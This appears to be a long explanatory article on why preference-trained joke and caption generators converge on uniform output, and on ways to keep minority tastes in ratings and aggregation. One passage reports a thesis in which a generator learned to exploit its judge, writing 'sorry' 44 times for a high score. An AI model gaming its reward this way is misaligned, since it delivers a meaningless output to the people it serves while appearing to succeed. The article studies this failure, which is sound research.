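A joke-writing system can use a learned score to retry until a joke passes a threshold, to write several jokes and keep the highest-scoring one, or to train the generator to write high-scoring jokes more often. Each method can turn a mild preference into nearly uniform output.

In the earlier example, three groups each love a different joke (A, B or D) and everyone ranks C second, which gives C twice the Bradley-Terry strength of each of the others. A reward model trained on such comparisons outputs the logarithm of a joke's strength, so C scores ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than the rest. Suppose a generator writes each of the four jokes a quarter of the time, and the reward model has learned these scores perfectly.

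### From two to one to a thousand to one

If only C passes, a system that retries without limit always outputs C. HUMORCHAIN allows five rewrites, and so six attempts. If each attempt independently had a 25% chance of producing C, the system would output C with probability 1 − 0.75⁶, or 82%. If two jokes pass, a system with unlimited retries outputs each of them half the time, even if one scores far higher.

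Picking the best of n candidates returns C whenever C is among them. The probability of that is 1 − 0.75ⁿ, which is 44% for two candidates, 68% for four and 90% for eight. The size of C's lead doesn't matter, so picking the best of eight would still return C 90% of the time if C won only 51% of its comparisons.

Training does take the size of the lead into account. Reinforcement learning on human preferences usually rewards a high average score but penalises the generator for moving away from its original behaviour. If p0_i is the original probability of joke i, p_i the new one and r_i its reward, training maximises

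Σ p_i r_i − β Σ p_i ln(p_i / p0_i),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one joke to another can't help, so r_i − β ln(p_i / p0_i) must be the same for every joke. Rearranging this makes p_i proportional to p0_i × exp(r_i / β).

With β at 1, C becomes twice as likely as each of the others and makes up 40% of the output. With β at 0.1, it becomes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as each of the others and makes up about 99.7% of the output.

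| How the system uses the score | C | Each other joke |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 25% | 25% |
| Up to six attempts, only C accepted | 82% | 6% |
| Best of eight | 90% | 3% |
| Training, β = 1 | 40% | 20% |
| Training, β = 0.1 | 99.7% | 0.1% |

A higher score doesn't guarantee more enjoyment. If C gives everyone 3 points of enjoyment and the other jokes each give 10 points to a third of people, the untrained generator averages 3.25 points per joke, and training with β at 0.1 lowers the average to 3.0. The loss is probably larger for anyone who asks more than once, because the reward model gives C the same score however many times the person has heard it.

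A real generator can write far more than four jokes, so it is better to think of C as a kind of joke than as a single joke. If a hundred different jokes share the top score, all three methods can keep all hundred. The amount of variety that remains therefore depends on how varied the high-scoring jokes are.

### Training caption writers

Zhang and colleagues (a different team from HUMORCHAIN's) tried several of these methods on *New Yorker* captions in *Humor in AI* (2024). They started with Mistral-7B, a small open model, and trained a reward model on readers' ratings. They used the reward model to pick the best of several captions and, separately, to train the generator by reinforcement learning. They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the generator on pairs of preferred and rejected captions without a separate reward model.

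GPT-4 models compared groups of ten generated captions with ten median entries for each of 91 cartoons. One test compared the groups as a whole, and the other compared the best caption from each. Higher scores in the last column mean that the generated captions differ more in meaning.

| Method | Whole group wins | Best caption wins | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8% | 12.6% | 0.535 |
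| Best of n | 35.7% | 10.4% | 0.487 |
| Imitating contest captions | 14.3% | 8.2% | 0.581 |
| Reinforcement learning | 24.7% | 13.2% | 0.599 |
| DPO | 31.3% | 30.2% | 0.708 |

Much as the arithmetic predicts, best-of-n improved the captions as a group but made them more alike, and the best of them got no better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reward model favoured a small set of good captions, none of them outstanding. These captions sound like joke C, though nobody tested whether the rejected ones had devoted fans.

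Reinforcement learning raised the win rate by ten points over its starting point, the version of the model that had learned to imitate contest captions. Best-of-n gained about as much over its own starting point. Reinforcement learning looks useless only when compared with the original model, which is not where it started. With only 91 cartoons, each win rate has a standard error of up to five points, so both gains are uncertain.

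With DPO, however, the variety of captions rose almost to the level of human entries, which scored about 0.75. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because the training data contained many different preferred captions for each cartoon. If so, preference training reduces variety only when the preferred examples are alike.

Later work has found it hard to gain anything from preference training. *HumorGen* generated 24 jokes for each of 1,200 prompts, four from each of six comic personas, and had a language model rank them. It trained a generator to imitate the top ten for each prompt, then applied DPO to pairs drawn from the top five and the bottom five. On a broader set of prompts, the version without DPO was rated 1128 and the version with it 1124, so the version without DPO should win 50.6% of their comparisons. The same language model judged the training jokes and the final ones, so DPO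 didn't improve even the score it was meant to raise. There may have been little left to gain, since imitating the top ten of 24 already selects for the judge's taste.

### A judge that rewards "sorry"

In *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Lange (2026) shows in more detail how such training fails. Lange trained a Bradley-Terry judge on the *New Yorker* ratings and a generator on the top tenth of human captions. Lange then trained the generator with reinforcement learning, which compared several captions for the same cartoon and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. In the main version, a caption's score combined the judge's score with a measure of whether the caption was surprising but still relevant to the cartoon.

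The judge picked the caption that readers preferred in 65% of test pairs, but it relied heavily on tone and form. For a cartoon of hunters camped on a mammoth's back, readers preferred "Pachydermatologists", while the judge picked "I prefer it to the spray". It also gave low scores to dialect, deliberate typos and unusually long captions. Some entries included a contestant's account name after an @ sign, and deleting it raised the score in 70.5% of cases.

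These are prediction errors rather than examples of majority-preference bias, because the readers' average favoured the captions that the judge rejected. But errors that favour generic captions over unusual ones would also make a generator's output more uniform.

Forty-six people then ranked three captions for each of 20 cartoons, which gave 920 rankings. A human caption came first in 66.4% of them, a caption from the generator before reinforcement learning in 18.9%, and one from the generator after it in 14.7%. Between the two generated captions, people preferred the one from before reinforcement learning 51.8% of the time, a difference that chance could easily produce.

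The generator had barely changed, so this result is not a fair test of one that had learned the judge's taste. When the training was repeated with several random seeds, 71% to 74% of the captions matched the earlier model's word for word. Removing the penalty changed almost nothing, so the penalty wasn't what limited the change. The formula above describes where training would end if it ran to completion, and at this learning rate it stopped far short.

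Training on the judge's score alone did change the generator when the learning rate was a hundred times higher. The average score rose from 0.846 to 1.093, but the generator, which had written 44 different captions for 44 cartoons, now wrote the same one for all of them. Such runs produced different captions depending on the reward, including "sorry" repeated 44 times and "Looks more like an miracle than an miracle". Lange tried teaching the judge to reject such strings, but it still scored repeated "sorry"s above real captions.

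So the output can become completely uniform without being anything a majority likes. No group of readers had voted for "sorry". The generator had begun producing a kind of text that was missing from the judge's training data, so the judge's scores for it were meaningless.

A more accurate judge may not solve this. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing models on the preferences of other language models, some of which reasoned before choosing while others answered directly. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of human stories, but in seven of eight matched settings, the writer trained by the direct judge reached a higher peak rating. One writer trained by a reasoning judge reached a rating of 803, then fell to 501 as training continued. The ratings came from a larger model trained on Reddit votes, so they don't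 show what people would think of the stories. Still, the results show that accuracy on existing texts is a poor test of a judge meant for training, because training changes the texts it has to judge.

### Twenty-five jokes and a river

Repetition also appears in general chatbots not trained specifically to write jokes. In 2023, Jentzsch and Kersting collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT. According to *HumorGen*, 90% of them repeated 25 templates. The result covers only that year's model, and it doesn't show whether preference training caused the repetition or whether those jokes were the most common ones in the model's training text.

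Jiang and colleagues, who collected the Infinity-Chat ratings, looked for the same thing in open-ended requests of all kinds. They gave 100 requests to more than 70 models and sampled 50 answers from each model per request. They converted the answers to embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. In the 25 models they examined most closely, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

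Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models from the same company gave exactly the same one. Jiang and colleagues called this the "Artificial Hivemind". In their best-known example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and reported that the answers formed two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

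Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues disputed much of this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026), objecting mainly to the baseline. Jiang and colleagues had compared the similarities they measured with those between answers to unrelated requests, which are only 0.1 to 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be more similar than that, because they share a topic and much of their vocabulary.

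Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them were above 0.8, depending on how the team identified different ideas. Jiang and colleagues had reported 61.2% above 0.8, about two to three times this baseline, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The comparison is rough because the 61.2% may be a share of averages, like the 79%, while the new baseline counts individual pairs.

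On closer inspection, the models' answers also showed one dominant metaphor for time and many rare alternatives, rather than the two clusters originally described. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 time metaphors from 43 of the original models and found that 90.2% contained a river and only 3.3% contained weaving. In 750 answers from 15 mostly newer models, 80.5% contained a river. The correction doesn't make the models look more original, though time was an unusually repetitive topic, among the least varied of the 12 that the team tested.

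Jiang and colleagues had concluded that only changes in training could make the answers more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this conclusion rested on the failure of one sampling method, which had never been shown to increase variety. They tried five new prompts, including one that told the model it was a poet who avoids clichés, and all five raised the variety of the embeddings. With the strongest prompt, the most common idea's share of the answers that could be classified fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, more answers couldn't be classified, and the team didn't test the quality of the metaphors. The claim that only training can help is therefore unsupported, though it is still unclear how much a better prompt can do.

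Neither team has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and perhaps most would if asked for one metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

### Why are the answers so similar?

Pooled preferences are one possible cause, through the arithmetic above. Some evidence suggests that preference training reduces variety in general, including a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues that Schaeffer and colleagues cite. But the *New Yorker* experiment found no such reduction from reinforcement learning or DPO. Even where preference training does reduce variety, pooling different tastes may not be the cause.

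Raters may all share a liking for familiar text, which *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) calls "typicality bias". Training can amplify this bias too. Suppose four jokes are equally funny, but the generator writes one of them 40% of the time and the others 20% each. If raters prefer the more common joke in 59% of its comparisons with the others, its reward is about 0.35 higher. Training with β at 0.1 then raises its advantage over each of the others from 2 to 1 to 64 to 1, so it makes up 64/67, or 96%, of the output. Every rater has the same slight bias, so this happens without a majority outvoting a minority.

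Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, could produce sameness before any rater is involved. If different companies use much the same text, their models will know the same jokes and metaphors. Some also train on text written by other models, which Jiang and colleagues suggest as a possible reason for similarities between different companies' models. The request itself may also be responsible, since many people asked to complete "as busy as a ..." would give the same answer.

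Three comparisons would help to separate these explanations. Researchers could sample a model before and after preference training, train a copy of it on each rater's own choices, and collect answers to the same requests from people who have no access to a chatbot. If only one explanation were true, we would expect these results:

| Explanation | Before preference training | Copies trained on one rater each | People's answers |
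|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled preferences | Varied | Favour different jokes | Varied |
| Typicality bias | Slightly uneven | Favour the same familiar jokes | Varied |
| Pretraining data | Already uniform | Change little | More varied than the model's |
| The request itself | Already similar | Change little | As similar as the model's |

Jiang and colleagues plan to make the first comparison by testing models that haven't yet been trained to follow instructions. Such a model continues a text instead of answering a request, so researchers would have to reword the request, and rewording alone can change the variety of the answers.

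These explanations can work together. Pretraining might make one joke slightly more common, a shared liking for the familiar might raise its score, and preference training might then eliminate the others. For jokes, the effect of pooling raters' choices is the least tested part of this account, because none of these experiments varied the pooling while keeping everything else the same. A direct test would use one generator and one set of raters, training one copy on everyone's choices together and a separate copy on each person's choices, with the same β throughout. If each person's copy repeated a different joke, pooling would explain the loss of variety between people, but the repetition within each copy would come from the training itself.

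## How can minority tastes be kept in the measurement?

The simplest remedy is to change only what researchers publish, keeping the same jokes, raters and model. Larger changes affect how a model learns, whose reaction it predicts, or how a system uses those predictions to choose a joke.

### Publishing more than the consensus label

In the three-taste example, a third of people get 10 points of enjoyment from joke A, the pun, and the rest get none. Everyone gets 4 from joke C, the mild remark about airports. If raters reported these numbers, researchers could publish any of the following.

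| | A | C |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Standard deviation | 4.7 | 0 |
| Yes votes if "funny" means at least 3 | 33% | 100% |
| Yes votes if "funny" means at least 5 | 33% | 0% |
| Share of raters who gave at least 8 | 33% | 0% |

The average makes C look better, and only the other rows show that A has devoted fans. C goes from unanimous approval in one row of yes votes to none in the other, which is why it is worth repeating a result under a second threshold. It also helps to describe the rater pool. If nine in ten raters were gamers, that would explain why they liked the oogiri answer about recruiting heroes.

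Readers can calculate all of this if the dataset includes each rater's answers. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a suitable format from LeWiDi, a series of contests on learning from disagreement between raters. Each text comes with every rater's label and ID, the soft label and the majority label. A separate file gives the raters' age and gender.

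A majority label can hide a consistent disagreement between groups, as happened in an earlier round of the contest. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) included 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration. Three Muslim immigrants in the UK and a control group of three had checked each tweet for hate speech. Whenever the two groups disagreed completely, the immigrants saw hate and the control group saw none. The contest settled these three-to-three ties at random, so the official labels did not reflect the clear pattern in the individual answers.

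Leaving out individual votes also creates work for later researchers. An existing collection of oogiri answers gave only the number of votes for each answer, so Murakami and colleagues had to collect the votes again from the website, with user IDs, before they could look for groups of users with similar taste.

The main drawback is the risk to raters' privacy. A list of the jokes someone enjoyed may reveal their attitudes to sex, religion or ethnic groups. One LeWiDi dataset has only 506 raters and gives their gender, age, ethnicity and up to six other attributes, which together could identify someone. Random IDs and broad age bands reduce the risk, but they work less well for the oogiri votes, because anyone could match a user's hundred or more votes to the website's public record.

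Publishing several measures also makes it easier to find one that looks good by chance. Suppose 10% of people love each of 1,000 jokes, and 20 people rate each joke. About 11 of the jokes will happen to be loved by six or more of their raters, so it will look as if at least 30% of people love them. Researchers can guard against this by choosing their measures in advance and showing the apparent minority favourites to new raters.

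### Training on the disagreement

A model can be trained on soft labels, which are the shares of raters who said yes to each joke. This stops it from exaggerating the gap between a joke that 30% of people like and one that 60% like. But the second joke still scores higher, so a system that keeps only the top joke will discard the first.

*SemEval-2021 Task 12* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021), the first LeWiDi contest, tested models on jokes and four other tasks. The joke training data came from the comparisons that Simpson and colleagues had collected. For the test, the organisers made 7,000 pairs from 1,000 new puns and had five people judge each pair. Models had to predict both the preferred joke and how the five votes would split.

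More than 100 groups signed up, but only one entered the final round. On the jokes, it scored an F1 of 0.513, compared with 0.557 for the organisers' own model. For the split of votes, the contest used cross-entropy,

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

where p is the share of raters who chose the first joke and q is the system's prediction. Lower scores are better, and a confident wrong prediction costs a lot. The entrant scored 3.697 and the organisers' model 0.728. The entrant had supposedly used that same model unchanged, so the organisers suspect a technical problem, perhaps that it submitted only definite choices.

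Even 0.728 is a poor score. Predicting an even split for every pair, without looking at the jokes, would score ln 2, or about 0.693, however the raters voted. If the organisers used natural logarithms, as is usual, their model predicted disagreement slightly worse than that.

On the other four tasks, which included labelling parts of speech and classifying photographs, Uma and colleagues trained the same model once on majority votes and once on soft labels. The model scored 1.4 to 5.2 F1 points higher with soft labels on each task, even though F1 counts only one answer per item as correct. They didn't report this comparison for jokes. Photographs of cats and dogs have a right answer, so a model can learn from the wrong votes which pictures are hard to recognise. Votes against a joke may come from taste, and it is an open question whether soft labels help as much there.

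A model can also predict each rater's label separately, from the text and the rater's ID, earlier answers or personal details. Adding up these predictions gives a soft label that also shows which raters are on each side. The 2025 contest tested this on irony and sarcasm, which are related to humour but not the same thing.

The best system got 28.9% of the individual irony labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most common answer. No other team did significantly better than that baseline. The results were better for sarcasm, which raters had scored from 1 to 6. The winner's predictions were off by 15.6% of the scale on average, compared with 23.9% for the baseline.

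The winning team, Opt-ICL, fine-tuned a language model and then put as many of the rater's earlier labels as possible into the prompt. The system performed much worse when the team removed these labels, but removing age, gender and other personal details made almost no difference. Another team, using a smaller model, found that nationality and ethnicity did help.

Using personal details also risks stereotyping. A model that relies on them will predict that two women of the same age and nationality laugh at the same things. Men and women in HaHackathon gave almost the same average ratings, so such a model would often be wrong about individuals. A rater's own answers are fairer evidence, and they were also more useful in the winning system.

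A model of one rater may learn her careless answers along with her taste, and about half the variation in Rosenbusch and Visser's individual joke ratings was noise. Testing the model on answers it hasn't seen shows whether it has learned anything stable. The sarcasm results suggest that it can, with only about 37 labels per rater. HaHackathon's raters averaged 111 ratings each, enough to try the same test on jokes. However, Leonardelli and colleagues point out that every rater in their test data also appeared in the training data, so the contest didn't measure how well such models predict new raters' answers.

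### A range of scores for each joke

Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed in 2023, needs no information about who the raters are. Instead of one score, it gives each output a range of possible scores, to allow for differences between people that the data don't record. In one version, output i has a mean μ_i and a variance σ_i², and

P(i beats j) = Φ((μ_i − μ_j) / √(σ_i² + σ_j²)),

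where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. Training finds the means and variances that best fit the same pairwise comparisons that an ordinary reward model uses.

Anonymous comparisons can reveal a spread of opinion about a joke if raters compare it with jokes of different quality. Suppose they compare both A and C with a weak joke that gives everyone an enjoyment of 1 and a strong joke that gives everyone an enjoyment of 9.

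| Opponent | A wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|
| Weak joke, worth 1 to everyone | 33% | 100% |
| Strong joke, worth 9 to everyone | 33% | 0% |

C does much worse against the better joke, as expected. A's result doesn't change, because its fans always choose it and nobody else does. A model can fit both results only by giving A a wide range of scores. The four jokes in the original example aren't enough to reveal this range, since one strength per joke already fits those comparisons perfectly.

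A normal distribution puts most scores near the middle, so it also poorly describes a joke that some people rate 10 and others rate 0. A second version of the method avoids this by learning a separate probability for each of several possible scores.

Once a system has estimated the range of scores for each joke, someone has to choose which part of the range to rank by. Ranking by the score that the most enthusiastic fifth of people would give puts A first, with 10 against 4. Ranking by the least enthusiastic fifth puts C first, with 4 against 0. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the low end to make a chatbot avoid answers that might be harmful. Ranking jokes this way would protect a small group that finds a joke offensive, but it would put A at an even greater disadvantage than ranking by the average does.

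Using the high end has the opposite problem, because it rewards a cruel joke as long as some people love it. People who dislike A lose only a few seconds, whereas a cruel joke can hurt people, and scores that treat boredom and hurt alike can't distinguish the two. Asking about offence separately, as HaHackathon did, lets a system reject jokes that hurt people and still reward jokes that only some people enjoy.

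The estimated range may also reflect noise. If a joke is so confusing that people answer at random, it will win about equally often against every other joke, as A does. Asking some raters the same question twice would show how much of the range is stable. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method on chatbot answers, so we don't yet know whether it can find the jokes that a minority loves.

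### Ten ratings from each listener

A system that can identify its listeners doesn't have to make one choice between A and C for all of them. Jester, a website that the University of California, Berkeley, launched in the late 1990s, recommended jokes to individual visitors. *Eigentaste* (Goldberg, Roeder and colleagues, 2001) describes how it worked. New visitors all rated the same ten jokes by clicking on a bar that ran from −10 to 10. The site then recommended others from its collection of 100.

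Goldberg and colleagues calculated how ratings of ten jokes correlated across users and reduced each user's ten ratings to two numbers that captured about half of the variation. They used these numbers to plot each user as a point on a plane, which they divided into rectangles. A new visitor received the jokes that other people in the same rectangle had rated highest. The team couldn't find an intuitive meaning for the two numbers, so the groups were not based on age, gender or any recognisable type of humour.

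They tested the method on 18,000 of the site's 57,000 users. The table shows the average error, as a share of the 20-point scale.

| Prediction for a new user | Error |
|---|---|
| The joke's average rating among all users | 20.3% |
| The rating by the single most similar user | 23.7% |
| The average among the 80 most similar users | 18.7% |
| Jester's method | 18.7% |

Ten ratings reduced the error by about 8% compared with using the joke's popularity, from 4.1 points to 3.7. Using the most similar user's rating gave less accurate predictions than using the whole crowd's, probably because one person's rating is so noisy.

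Some of that 8% may have nothing to do with taste in jokes. A visitor who rates all ten jokes highly will probably rate the next one highly too, which makes her score easier to predict but doesn't help the site choose a joke for her. Lemire (2005) adjusted several recommendation methods to remove the effects of how generous users were and how much of the scale they used. The adjusted version of Jester's method was 20% better than the original, which suggests that rating habits had made the original perform worse.

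*When are recommender systems useful?* (Blattner, Hunziker and Laureti, 2007) provides a better baseline, the user's own average rating. On Jester's data, this predicted her next rating much better than the joke's average did. Methods that used the ratings of similar people did much better still. A user's average is the same for every joke, so this improvement must come from differences in which jokes people like. But for films, the average rating did almost as well as the complicated methods. Blattner and colleagues point out that people choose films they expect to enjoy, whereas Jester's visitors rated whatever joke came up.

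They attribute Jester's results to the wider range of correlations between users for jokes (a standard deviation of 0.16) than for films (0.05). The figure for jokes is weaker evidence than the predictions, because if two users have 30 to 40 jokes in common, chance alone would give a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.19.

Newer methods haven't always improved on the old ones. *Radial Neighborhood Smoothing Recommender System* (2025) tested a new technique on a later set of Jester ratings, which has about 14 ratings per user. The technique beat every method it was compared with on films and video games, but on jokes it was slightly worse than the standard method of finding users with similar ratings.

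Ten ratings are a practical minimum rather than an optimum. An earlier version of Jester asked for 25. *The Cold-start Problem* (2021) suggests finding the right number for a given system by counting how many ratings a user has to give before further ratings stop moving her between groups. Fewer may be enough if the system only has to choose between a few options. *Learning to Actively Learn* (2020) sorted the tastes of 14,116 Jester users into ten lists of jokes. Four yes-or-no questions would be enough to find a user's list if every answer were reliable and each question split the remaining lists as evenly as possible. Real answers are noisy, so it would take more.

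Jester's jokes ranged from puns to grossly offensive ones, so a personal recommender will learn that some people want offensive jokes and supply more of them. Predicting their taste correctly doesn't settle whether it should. A site's operators can choose which jokes to allow and personalise within that set, although a strict limit will shut out fans of dark humour who mean no harm. A user's taste profile is also sensitive, for the same reason published ratings are. A system that needs only ten ratings can at least ask for them again at each visit instead of storing them.

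### Describing the listener instead of asking her

A persona prompt tells a language model to judge jokes as a certain kind of person would, and it needs no ratings. Evidence from humour studies on whether this works is mixed. Zhou and colleagues found that personas barely helped GPT-4o predict *New Yorker* readers' choices, but Murakami and colleagues found that one persona brought Gemini's judgments clearly closer to those of a group of oogiri fans.

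The two results are compatible, because the first study counted correct choices and the second compared general preferences, such as liking dialogue. A model can match a group's general preferences more closely and still pick the wrong joke most of the time. Neither study tested whether a persona predicts what one real person finds funny.

In *LikeBench*, Rahman, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could learn a user's preferences, including her sense of humour, from conversation alone. They argue that ordinary preference training produces models that satisfy many users moderately but none deeply. In each test, a model talks over ten sessions to a simulated user, who scores each reply from 1 to 5 on up to seven qualities, including whether any humour suits her taste.

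Most models improved little or not at all as the conversations went on. Remembering users' details wasn't enough either. DeepSeek R1 recalled them less accurately than Qwen3 (86% against 93%) but scored 28% higher for likability. The test's weakness is that it involved no real people. One language model wrote the 50 user profiles, and another played the users. Language models' judgements of jokes match one another more closely than they match people's, so a simulated fan of dark humour may laugh at what a model predicts such a person would like, rather than at what real fans find funny.

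Persona prompts can lead to stereotyping even more easily than demographic data, because the model guesses the rest of a person's traits from a short description. Ratings don't have this problem, and the contest on irony and sarcasm suggests that they are also more informative. A persona may still be a reasonable first guess for someone who hasn't rated anything, as long as their own ratings soon replace it.

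### Choosing by lottery or in proportion

A system that can't tell its listeners apart can still use a different aggregation rule. Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries, which choose a joke at random with probabilities calculated from the comparisons. For each pair of jokes, the rule subtracts the share of raters who prefer the second from the share who prefer the first. A lottery is maximal if no other joke, or mixture of jokes, would beat it on average. Computers can find a maximal lottery quickly. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also prove that one can be approximated with an existing training method, in which a model learns to win comparisons against any rival answer.

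In the earlier cycle of X, Y and Z, the maximal lottery picks each joke a third of the time. A Bradley-Terry model scores all three equally, so small accidents in training could decide which one a chatbot repeats. Adding near-copies of a joke doesn't change the other jokes' chances in the lottery, but it can change the result of a Borda count.

However, if one joke beats every other in a majority vote, a maximal lottery always chooses it, even if minorities prefer other jokes. This helps the majority of three people out of five whose favourite colour lost the Borda count, but it doesn't help the fans of A, B and D, because C beats each of those jokes by two to one.

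Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, aim instead to give each group's favourite a share of the output that reflects the size of the group. Anonymous comparisons don't show how large the groups are, but they set an upper limit. Everyone whose favourite is A chooses A in every comparison, so the share of such people can't be larger than A's worst win rate. If u_i is joke i's worst win rate, the method tells joke i with probability

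u_i / Σ_j u_j.

Counting ties as half a win, the worst win rate is 67% for C and 33% each for A, B and D. Dividing each rate by their total, 167%, gives C 40% of the output and A, B and D 20% each.

Joke C gets the largest share although it is nobody's favourite. The comparisons would look the same if two thirds of people liked C best and the rest liked it least. Kim and colleagues prove that no method can recover the true shares from anonymous comparisons. If researchers know each rater's favourite, they can instead pick a rater at random and tell that person's favourite joke, which gives A, B and D a third each.

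| Rule | Average enjoyment if C is worth 4 | Average enjoyment if C is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Always C | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 3.60 | 3.20 |
| A random rater's favourite | 3.33 | 3.33 |

If C is worth 4, sharing out the jokes more fairly makes the average listener worse off, because two thirds of the people who hear A, B or D get nothing from it.

Kim and colleagues found a similar trade-off with real preferences. Using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, they found that people would prefer the film chosen by standard preference training to a random one 78% of the time, compared with 60% for the proportional method. But the proportional method recommended every film at least 49% as often as its share of first places would justify, while standard training never recommended some groups' favourites. A setting lets the designer choose a balance between the two methods,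 but Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can both guarantee every group a share and always choose an option that beats all others.

The benefit was less consistent for a small language model trained on another model's preferences instead of people's. When groups preferred different styles of answer, the worst-served group got 50% of its fair share, compared with 38% under standard training. When groups wanted different levels of expertise, the figures were 14% and 13%.

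A rule that guarantees every group a share also guarantees one to people who enjoy jokes at others' expense. Designers can remove such jokes from the list before applying the rule, but then whoever draws up the list decides which minority tastes deserve protection.

### Letting people choose

Variety is much more useful when people can choose from it. A website that offers A, B and D side by side has a favourite for everyone, but without headings a visitor has to read all three to find the one she likes. She gets 10 points in total, while three mild remarks as good as C would have given her 12. Headings such as "pun", "absurd" and "dark" would let her skip the other two, and would warn people who don't want to see the dark joke.

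A chatbot that tells one joke at a time has to guess the listener's favourite. If it guesses right with probability q, she gets 10q points on average, so guessing is better than telling C whenever q is above 40%. Picking at random is right 33% of the time, so the model needs to be only slightly better than chance. Even Jester's modest improvement over popularity therefore looks promising, although real tastes are less clear-cut.

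The chatbot can also choose a joke for each listener. It can tell C to a stranger and switch to A, B or D once her reactions make one of them more than 40% likely to be her favourite. Asking "Would you like a pun, something absurd or something dark?" would often reveal her taste immediately, without a stored profile or a guess based on her age.
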